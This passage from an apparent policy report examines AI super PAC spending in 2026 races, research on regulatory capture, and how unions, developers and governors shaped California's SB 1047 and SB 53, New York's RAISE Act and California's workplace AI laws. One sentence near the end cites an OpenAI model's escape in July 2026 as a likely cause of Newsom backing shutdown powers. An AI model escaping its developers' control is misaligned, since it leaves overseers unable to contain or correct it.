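| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
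| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The New York and South Carolina figures are Stan's, and the others come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

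Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, was the obvious test case. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, 42 percent of their spending on congressional primaries. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, perhaps because it counted more groups. Bores lost to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment." Voters who wanted frontier rules could have chosen either man, so the result is very little evidence of how popular the RAISE Act was. It does suggest that $15 million from a safety-minded network cannot guarantee a seat for someone who co-wrote a frontier law.

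Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah Senate in June after attacking AI super PACs by name, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and most of Leading the Future's money for November went to safe seats. A network that mostly supports candidates who are already expected to win will have an impressive record but little effect on who sits in Congress, though the winners may still be grateful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) makes the same point about the industry's claims of success. By White's count, most of the money in competitive races backed losers.

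That count, however, combines AI money with cryptocurrency money. The industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, and spent $74.7 million on those nine. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. All nine losers were also Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress that night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits voters' anger over data centers for the Democratic victories, which is plausible, but a national swing would have beaten some of these candidates even without any AI spending. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a pro-regulation Democratic group, bought $2.5 million of advertising against Republican senators in Ohio and Kansas. Both senators lost, but they too might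 have lost without that spending.

Guardrails' record is too short to judge. Its candidate won in North Carolina, but the three House races it announced in October (in Montana, Arizona and California) were too close to call the next morning.

Election reports also do not show spenders' motives. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, an arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas, as a Trump conservative and never explicitly mentioned AI. Voters would not have learned from the ad that AI policy was at stake, so Gober's win cannot count as a mandate for light regulation. Some payments are even harder to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's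 analysis, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

A donor's safety label also does not predict which candidates it will oppose. Fortune (2026) reported that in the March Illinois primaries, a super PAC from Leading the Future's network and another with funding from Anthropic both worked against progressives who wanted relatively heavy AI regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy. Such candidates are often labor's closest allies. A safety network that takes a developer's money can therefore support frontier provisions in general and still campaign against politicians who would combine them with occupational protections.

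### What researchers have measured

Interviews can cover some of what the filings leave out. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture regulation, meaning turn it toward their own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten named influence over academic research. These were informed opinions from before the first US frontier laws, and the study did not measure how often any of the methods worked. But if the experts were right, the most effective influence occurs before there is a bill to list in a filing.

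Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argued that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit AI companies. If a bill is changed to require compliance with an industry standard instead of an outside audit, it may contain more safety language than before and still be weaker. Anyone who judged what a coalition had won by counting mentions of safety would record that change as strengthening the bill.

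*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 40 dockets from 10 federal agencies, each a proposed rule or a request for information closely related to AI. The researchers dropped attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical submissions from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand.

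At equal length, comments from universities and civil-society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and trade associations' comments had about 1.7 times as many. The researchers had expected the reverse, that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical information. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 42 percent of all the research that commenters cited and 64 percent of the businesses' own research that they cited. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organizations of every type, and 38 commenters were responsible for 55 percent of it.

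This is evidence against one route to capture, but it doesn't show that business lacks influence, because the study measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. A company that can meet the responsible official in person may not need to cite sources in its comments. The design also limits what the study can show about labor. The researchers sorted commenters into six types, which did not include unions, and removed mass campaigns because earlier research found that they had little effect. Such campaigns are one of the few things a union can organize more easily than a think tank can.

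Even a direct reply from an agency does not prove that a comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite work by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they were rejecting, apparently to protect the rule in court. A union whose letter is mentioned in a rule's preamble may therefore have had its request rejected.

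*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, is the standard general work on political influence. They sampled 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on and followed each for four years. Policy did not change at all on roughly six in ten. Each side's resources only weakly predicted which side got what it wanted, partly because rich and poor organizations often join the same side, as Anthropic and small safety nonprofits do. Another reason is that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, so the wealthy often only need to preserve it.

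The advantage of the status quo should help opponents of a new frontier provision, who only need to delay it. Once a state enacts the provision, the advantage shifts to its supporters, and a developer that wants it gone must win a repeal or a federal override. Union support might therefore matter most when a bill needs one more committee vote and least when a popular law is already in force. A union's endorsement of a failed bill is also weak evidence against the union, because most attempts to change policy fail.

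A bill's chance of passing also depends on which legislature it is in. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether 99 AI bills would pass. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance, and a language model that read the bill's text scored 0.80. If unions endorse more bills in the California legislature than in Congress, the bills they endorse will pass more often even if the endorsements have no effect, so a fair comparison of endorsed and unendorsed bills has to stay within one legislature.

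### Tracing a clause

Spending totals and passage rates are too coarse to show whether a bill was strengthened or diluted. A better approach is to track individual clauses from draft to draft, as historians do with treaties. This is slow but requires only public documents.

1. Collect every published version of the bill, with dates, and mark each change to the frontier provision. Classify the change as stricter, weaker or neutral before looking at who wanted it.
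2. Collect dated requests from all sides: letters, testimony, proposed amendments and press statements. A request counts only if it came before the change and was specific enough to fail.
3. Match changes to requests. Shared wording is stronger evidence than a shared idea.
4. List the rival explanations and look for evidence of each. Another group may have asked first, the sponsor may have copied a different state's law, a budget committee may have wanted to save money, or an incident may have changed everyone's mind.
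5. Count the requests that legislators refused, and check what happened to similar clauses in bills where the group took no part.

Suppose the April version of a bill requires an outside audit of frontier developers. In May a union asks that auditors interview employees in private, and the June version includes such a clause. Given the timing, the union's request may have led to the clause, but the June text would be the same if a safety group had made the request in March, or if the sponsor's staff had already drafted the clause and invited the union to write in support.

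Comparing a clause's wording with the union's own language can help show whether the union caused the change. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 3 that it did. The clause would have a 60 percent chance of closely following the union's language if the union caused the change, and a 10 percent chance if it did not. A close match is therefore six times as likely if the union was responsible, and finding one raises the odds to 6 to 3, or a probability of about 67 percent. If the texts share only the general idea, which might happen 30 percent of the time with union influence and 20 percent without it, the odds rise only to 1 to 2. To make this calculation, the researcher has to estimate how likely the match would have been without the union's influence.

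Refused requests deserve as much attention as granted ones. A union that asked for twelve changes and got only the two easiest to grant has less influence than a reader would infer from its press release about those two. Granted requests can also overstate a group's influence because groups choose their requests partly by what legislators are likely to accept. A lobbyist who hears that an amendment is coming also has reason to request it in writing before it appears.

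Some influence leaves no change to trace. If a union's threat to withdraw its support keeps an audit in the bill, the text of the clause stays the same. The only evidence may be that legislators removed similar audits from comparable bills, and there are few comparable bills. A sponsor who expects the building trades to object may leave a power to halt releases out of the first draft, so no opponent has to ask for its removal. Conversations in a governor's office leave even less evidence. Interviews with staff can fill some of these gaps, but people who worked on a bill tend to remember their own part as decisive. Clause tracing can therefore rule out some claims of influence, such as when the change came before the request, and make others more probable, but it cannot show what the legislature would have done if the union had not intervened.

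## Unions as supporters of frontier-safety bills in California and New York

Unions endorsed two of the most contested AI bills in the United States, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating for lighter requirements. Public records allow readers to examine fairly closely what the unions' endorsements achieved, because published drafts show which clauses lawmakers kept, and letters and committee analyses often show who had objected to the others.

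### SB 1047 and its amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their own precautions and follow them.

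A California State Assembly analysis from June 2024 lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. It lists 39 supporters in all, mostly safety groups, student clubs and AI start-ups. The only union among them was the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents janitors, care workers and many public employees. The California Chamber of Commerce led 19 opponents, including several technology associations, a fuel retailers' alliance and a trade group for traffic barricades.

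The committee made the bill stricter that month. An earlier draft had set up optional accreditation for outside auditors, and the committee made audits compulsory from 2028. It also closed a loophole for developers who copied a model onto different hardware. The bill had offered an exemption for harmless models, but the chamber, which opposed the bill, pointed out that a developer had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed and abolished the exemption, so every covered developer would have to assess its model's risks. The committee's staff explained these changes by citing loopholes, unclear wording and the chamber's objection, and did not credit SEIU with any of them.

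Most of the changes in August went in the opposite direction. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if it changed, and Wiener's amendments followed on 15 August. The reasons in the table come mainly from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors.

| August 2024 change | Effect on the bill | Reason or objection behind it |
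|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat | Weaker | Worry about premature enforcement |
| No penalty of perjury for false certifications | Weaker | Worry about criminal liability |
| No new Frontier Model Division; an existing agency takes its main duties | Weaker | Worry about too much bureaucracy |
| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" of safety | Weaker | Developers cannot foresee every harm |
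| Developers specify tests before release instead of before training | Weaker | Testing plans change as work proceeds |
| No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on further training of an existing model | Narrower | Open-source developers feared liability |
| No duty to publish uniform prices | Narrower | Start-ups and larger companies objected |
| Safety protocols and audit reports become public | Stricter | The division that would have received them was gone |
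| Binding rules for auditors, and penalties if they lie | Stricter | To keep audits honest |
| Simpler whistleblower duties for contractors; officials may publish reports | Mixed | None given |

Calvin had an interest in making the concessions look modest, and he often attributes them only to "stakeholders". Other documents narrow down who these stakeholders were. The chamber had complained in June about criminal liability and about punishing developers for misuse they failed to foresee. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quotes Wiener as saying he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that he also mentioned the open-source community. None of these accounts connects an August amendment to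 a union.

The concessions narrowly won over one company, Anthropic. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, it placed the new text about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition still opposed the bill, and the chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it.

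By then, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI had all written letters opposing SB 1047, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had led a campaign to kill it. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, both Democratic members of Congress from the San Francisco area, also opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Khanna's statement and a letter from another California Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, when it asked Newsom for a veto. Democratic state legislators who voted for the bill were therefore defying prominent members of their own party, but it still passed both houses by wide margins in late August.

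### Jobs or public safety?

More unions joined over the summer. A press release from the sponsors, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, lists SEIU, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the Iron Workers and the state labor federation. More than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, and over 120 employees of frontier AI companies also supported the bill.

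In its letter to Newsom, SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 on public safety grounds. The Verge reported that the union pointed to the bill's safeguards against disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union mentioned its members only to show that it knew AI could do harm, citing fake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, which SB 1047 would have done little to address. More than 125 Hollywood figures, including the union's president and its chief negotiator, told Newsom in an open letter that the bill was about protecting everyone and not about protecting artists.

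The union was following 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly on matters such as digital replicas and copyright, and had never before backed one outside its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. In Yandle's terms, it was behaving like a Baptist. But the letter does not rule out other motives, because a public-safety argument is also the natural one to make for a bill with no job clause. The president of the National Organization for Women, which wrote to Newsom at the same time, described SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account, and some unions may have seen it the same way. The actors' union's motives may also differ from those of unions representing grocery workers or ironworkers.

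SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in September, after the legislature had finished. A California governor can sign or veto such a bill but cannot rewrite it, so the union's letter could only help persuade him to sign. The bill's supporters had political influence with him. The film director J.J. Abrams, who signed the Hollywood letter, had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and other signers had helped him defeat a recall in 2021. Supporters also made over 4,000 calls to his office in September.

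Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. In the passages that Assembly staff later quoted, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The chamber had made almost the same complaint in June, that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. Many critics shared this view, so the match does not prove that the chamber persuaded him, but it is closer than any match between a union's argument and a clause of the bill.

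The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) also mentions more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI that Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days. Two of them, on digital replicas, were SAG-AFTRA's own. An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that some suspected he had signed these to distract from a coming veto, while others still trusted him. If the suspicion was right, the union's occupational bills made it somewhat easier politically for Newsom to reject the frontier bill, but one secondhand remark made before the veto is weak evidence for that.

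### What came back in SB 53

Wiener began again with a much smaller bill, SB 53. In March 2025 it contained only protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed 16 supporters in April, none of them a union, and had received no timely opposition. Three Senate committees passed the bill with no votes against it, according to a later California Legislature analysis, and the full Senate approved it 37 to 0.

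The bill grew after June, when a panel that Newsom had set up following his veto published its report. The panel's leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. The report covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener presented the expanded bill as a way to put the report into law. His office also stressed that the bill would codify developers' voluntary safety commitments.

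In July an Assembly committee strengthened the bill again, and CalMatters' transcript of the hearing shows Wiener accepting the changes. The bill still contained an audit requirement on 20 August, according to another California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers removed that requirement, along with much else, in the first days of September.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
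|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None; based on computing and training cost | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Outside audit | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
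| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing for training; 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offense would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

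Lawmakers narrowed the bill in September "to address opposition concerns", committee staff wrote in a California State Assembly analysis. The change was big enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to committee, where the chair allowed two witnesses from each side two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The governor's panel gave the bill legitimacy, and Newsom could hardly object to the general approach of a report he had commissioned. But the report did not determine the bill's text. Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement, although the panel had emphasized independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the panel had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small firms can build dangerous models. The chamber used this warning to argue that SB 53 should cover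 more companies.

Developers were much friendlier this time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, praising it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and other leading companies already did and keep competitors from abandoning those practices to save time or money. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the bill "a step in that direction," referring to the balance his company wanted between safeguards and innovation. The chamber and two technology associations still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but they thanked him for the improvements.

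Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). His main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models. That objection applied equally to SB 53, which used the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue. The lighter duties and the developers' change of attitude therefore explain his signature better than the reasoning in his veto message.

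### Whistleblowers and CalCompute

By September 2025, three labor organizations supported SB 53: the state labor federation, SEIU California and a council of the Iron Workers. SAG-AFTRA and UFCW, which had backed SB 1047, were not listed as supporters. If labor shaped any part of the bill, it was most likely the whistleblower clause, which amended the Labor Code, or the CalCompute clause, which included seats for unions.

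Labor does not appear to have originated SB 53's whistleblower clause. SB 1047 already had one in June 2024, and SB 53 included its clause from the start, before any union appeared among the bill's supporters. A coalition that included the bill's three sponsors defended the clause in an April letter. The coalition argued that an employee who reports a danger at an AI company often has no legal protection, because the dangerous practice may not break any law.

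Unions also failed to keep the whistleblower clause broad. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves a version that covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, as well as ordinary employees and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September, lawmakers narrowed the coverage to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the change excluded many people who might notice a problem.

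The Assembly's analysis shows that an eligible employee can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. The newspaper therefore slightly overstates the law's limits when it says the law protects almost nobody until harm has occurred. In the newspaper's account of how the clause was narrowed, Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, and he defended the result as a balance. Encode, a safety organization that sponsored the bill, thus accepted narrower protection for workers, while unions remained on the list of supporters.

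Unions may still have disliked the change. The Assembly's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Two other organizations, Oakland Privacy and the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, told the Public Press that they were unhappy with the narrower clause, but the analysis of 11 September still lists both as supporters.

There is better evidence that labor influenced the CalCompute clause. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 would have required the state to consult national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and businesses about the computing cluster, and did not mention unions. The March 2025 text of SB 53 added representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations" to the 14-member body that would plan the cluster, but did not fix their number of seats. It also required the planners to follow labor law and to recommend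 ways to prioritize the existing public-sector workforce. By September the bill guaranteed unions three seats, appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly.

Few groups other than unions would ask for a preference for current public employees, and SEIU represents many of them. The guarantee of seats also appeared in the same months that labor groups began supporting the bill. Without a dated request, though, it remains possible that Wiener's staff offered the seats to attract endorsements or copied standard language from other California bills.

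The three union seats were a small gain in any case. The planning body would write a report and then dissolve, and the CalCompute clause would take effect only if lawmakers funded it. Opponents of SB 1047 had mocked that bill's version as "a mere feasibility study" in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. CalCompute also places no duty on developers, so the union seats neither strengthened nor weakened the rules on catastrophic risk.

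California publishes each version of a bill but does not record who asked for the changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his staff declined to name the people involved. The Senate released letters that organizations had sent to committees but withheld any direct communication with Wiener.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53 in June 2025. When Hochul signed it in December, her office announced the new reporting deadline, penalties and enforcement arrangements. The legislature enacted the agreed text in 2026.

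| Provision | RAISE as the legislature passed it | RAISE after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
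| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both of the New York bill's maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, as SB 53's maximum had three months earlier. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained a specialized office, which California lacks. The office could matter more than the penalties if it employs people who understand the companies' safety plans.

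Developers and investors led the campaign to weaken RAISE. The San Francisco Public Press, relying partly on reporting by City & State New York, reports that OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future lobbied Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53. She then sent legislators a draft that crossed out their whole bill and replaced it with language "taken nearly verbatim" from California's law. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, negotiated to the last minute and saved some of the stronger provisions.

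No union appears on either side in this account. That is weak evidence that unions stayed out, because a union leader can call a governor without telling a reporter, and labor has long been powerful in New York politics. But what happened to the bill's whistleblower protections is consistent with low union involvement. Staff in California described a version of RAISE that protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, but New York ended up relying on its existing whistleblower law. The loss may be small, because that law already covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Still, a union would have had more reason to defend a separate clause on AI companies than any other part of the bill.

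SB 53 influenced the final RAISE Act more than any union did. Newsom signed a light law first, which gave Hochul a finished text to copy and let developers make the reasonable-sounding request that two large states have the same rules. Wiener's concessions in September 2025 therefore also affected New York. A union that wanted stricter frontier rules across the country would have done best to fight for the audit requirement in Sacramento that summer.

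### Political cover or decoration?

Supporters of an alliance between unions and safety groups can reasonably cite these bills in its favor. SB 1047 had influential Democratic opponents, and a large union's endorsement gave legislators another Democratic constituency to point to. Labor groups came out in support of SB 53 between April and September 2025, as the bill expanded and businesses began to oppose it. They also made it harder to dismiss frontier safety as a concern of only a few AI researchers and start-ups. In the model from the second section, union support would give legislators extra credit for voting yes.

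The votes suggest that few legislators needed union support to vote for the bills. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 when SEIU was the only union listed as a supporter. SB 53 began with no union listed and did not lose a vote in its Senate committees. Endorsements could still have mattered in the Assembly, where both bills faced their hardest lobbying, but SB 1047's wide margins there make it unlikely that one group decided the outcome. To show otherwise, a researcher would need to find legislators who changed their minds after hearing from a union.

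The governor's two decisions give even less support to the idea that unions provide political cover. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had five named labor supporters, and signed a second bill that had three. This does not mean that union support hurt SB 1047, because the second bill required much less of developers and had Anthropic's clear endorsement. Both differences probably mattered more to him than having two fewer labor supporters.

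The two bills' audit requirements are a better test of what endorsements protect. SB 1047 kept its audit requirement in August 2024, and Wiener strengthened the rules for auditors. A year later, lawmakers deleted the audit requirement from SB 53, although it would not have begun until 2030. SEIU supported both bills, so its endorsement cannot explain the different results. The veto of SB 1047 is a more plausible explanation, because Wiener had learned from it that a strong bill might not become law.

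None of the three labor organizations is known to have threatened to withdraw its support over the audit. Union leaders did threaten Newsom politically over the replacement and surveillance of workers. *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* reports that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labor federation, warned that he would face questions about AI and the technology industry outside California, and that other leaders said inaction could damage his hopes for the presidency. The federation also sponsored the workplace bill that followed Newsom's 2025 veto, according to a California State Assembly analysis, whereas it was one of more than fifty supporters of SB 53.

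On this evidence, developers and governors determined the final frontier provisions, and union support had no traceable effect on them. Union support may have made SB 1047 and SB 53 somewhat easier to pass and may have secured the seats on CalCompute's planning body. There is also no sign that unions weakened a frontier provision in any of the three bills. They did not ask for a job clause in exchange for their support, and every weakening with a known source was a response to complaints from developers, business groups or the open-source community.

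### Frontier bills elsewhere in 2026

Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, requires the outside audit that California had deleted, which shows that such a requirement was politically possible. California and New York had already required developers to publish safety plans, so developers had less reason to fight over the basic framework, and the debate could move on to checking whether companies follow their plans. As in California, assessing a union endorsement in Illinois would require checking whether the union asked for the audit before it appeared in the text and whether it would have opposed the bill without one.

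In Utah, the Republican White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a member of the same party, to drop his transparency bill. A union's endorsement is likely to carry less weight with Republican legislators there than with Democrats in Sacramento, and could even hurt the bill if it made it look partisan.

Newsom also changed his position. In 2024 he vetoed a bill, supported by five labor organizations, that included mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement, but his recommendations of November 2026 included independent testing and shutdown powers. The OpenAI model's escape in July 2026 is a more likely cause of the change than union support, which the 2024 bill already had.

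## Worker-protection bills and competition for legislative time in California

California's unions had their own AI bills in each of the three years after SB 1047 was introduced. In 2024 Newsom signed two bills for performers and vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 he signed SB 53 and vetoed labor's main AI bill. In 2026 he signed most of what unions asked for, and the closest thing to a new frontier AI law was a pair of bills about AI auditors. Newsom tended to reject a broad bill and sign a narrower one the next year, whichever coalition backed it. That explanation fits the bills' histories better than the idea that each kind of bill crowded out the other, although crowding out would produce roughly the same alternation.

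### The bills of 2024 and 2025

| Year | Bill | Sponsor, or author where marked | Main opponents | Final action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AB 2602 and AB 1836: digital replicas | SAG-AFTRA | — | Signed | Protection for performers |
| 2024 | AB 2286: human operator in heavy driverless trucks | Teamsters | Driverless-vehicle companies | Vetoed | Regulators already had authority |
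| 2024 | SB 1047: frontier safety | Three safety and policy groups | State chamber, large developers | Vetoed | Covered only the largest models and ignored how people use them |
| 2025 | SB 7: automated management | State labor federation | State chamber and other employers' groups | Vetoed | Notices too broad; ban on relying on customer ratings |
| 2025 | SB 53: frontier safety | Three safety and policy groups | State chamber, two technology associations | Signed | Balance between safety and innovation |
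| 2026 | SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331, AB 1883: dismissal, layoffs, surveillance | State labor federation, with the Teamsters on three | State chamber, Farm Bureau and other employers | Signed | Keeping people at the center of work |
| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405: AI auditors | McNerney and Bauer-Kahan (authors) | Business Software Alliance | Signed | New safeguards |
| 2026 | SB 833: AI in critical infrastructure | McNerney (author) | — | Held in committee | None given |

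The two digital-replica laws of 2024 deal with contracts and consent. AB 2602 voids a contract term letting a studio replace a performer's work with a digital copy, but only if both the contract does not describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. AB 1836 requires permission from a dead performer's estate to use a digital copy of the performer. These laws could have hurt SB 1047 only by using up something it needed. They did not deprive it of legislative time, since the legislature passed all three bills.

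Worker-protection bills more likely compete with AI safety bills for political credit than for legislative time. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom cited the AI bills he had just signed. However, he could have made the same point without the two digital replica laws by citing the other bills.

In September 2024, Newsom also vetoed a major labor bill, AB 2286, which would have required a trained human operator in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters argued that the bill would make roads safer, but they also had a stake in it because it would have protected their members' jobs. Newsom had vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 316, in 2023. The union backed a similar requirement in Massachusetts, where legislators had not enacted it by the end of 2025. In 2024, Newsom turned down a labor bill and a safety bill that technology companies strongly opposed, and signed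 narrower ones, so he did not simply favor labor over safety groups.

The order reversed in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI bill, on 29 September and vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", two weeks later. If either bill crowded out the other, SB 53 crowded out SB 7. The passages of his veto message that legislative staff later quoted object to SB 7's provisions and do not mention SB 53, though he may have felt freer to veto a popular AI bill after signing a prominent one.

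Even if 2024 and 2025 both count as clean splits, with one kind of bill winning and the other losing, they are weak evidence that the two kinds compete. If each kind won half the time, independently of the other, exactly one would win in half of all sessions, and two sessions in a row would split this way a quarter of the time.

### The package of September 2026

In February 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other early presidential primary states joined a coalition telling Newsom to back limits on workplace AI if he wanted their support in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills on labor's priority list and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

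On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four bills sponsored by the state labor federation. SB 947 limits firing and discipline by software. SB 951 requires employers to tell workers when AI causes a mass layoff, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It also requires the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions.

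SB 951 is mainly a law about information. While it was before the Assembly, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) explained that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and where AI contributes to layoffs. As introduced, the bill would have required employers with at least 75 workers to give 90 days' notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). The bill also suited Newsom's plans, since in May he had ordered a review of the state's existing layoff-notice law, one of several directives described in Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*.

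The other two bills restrict surveillance. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict a worker's emotional state, or to collect neural data (data about nervous system activity). A call center, for example, could not use such a tool to decide from a worker's face or voice that she is angry. AB 1331 is much narrower and bans workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms.

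Earlier in September, Newsom had signed several bills that were each backed by a single union. A communications workers' union sponsored AB 1609, which gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes of asking. A teachers' union sponsored AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. None of these laws adds or removes safety duties for frontier developers.

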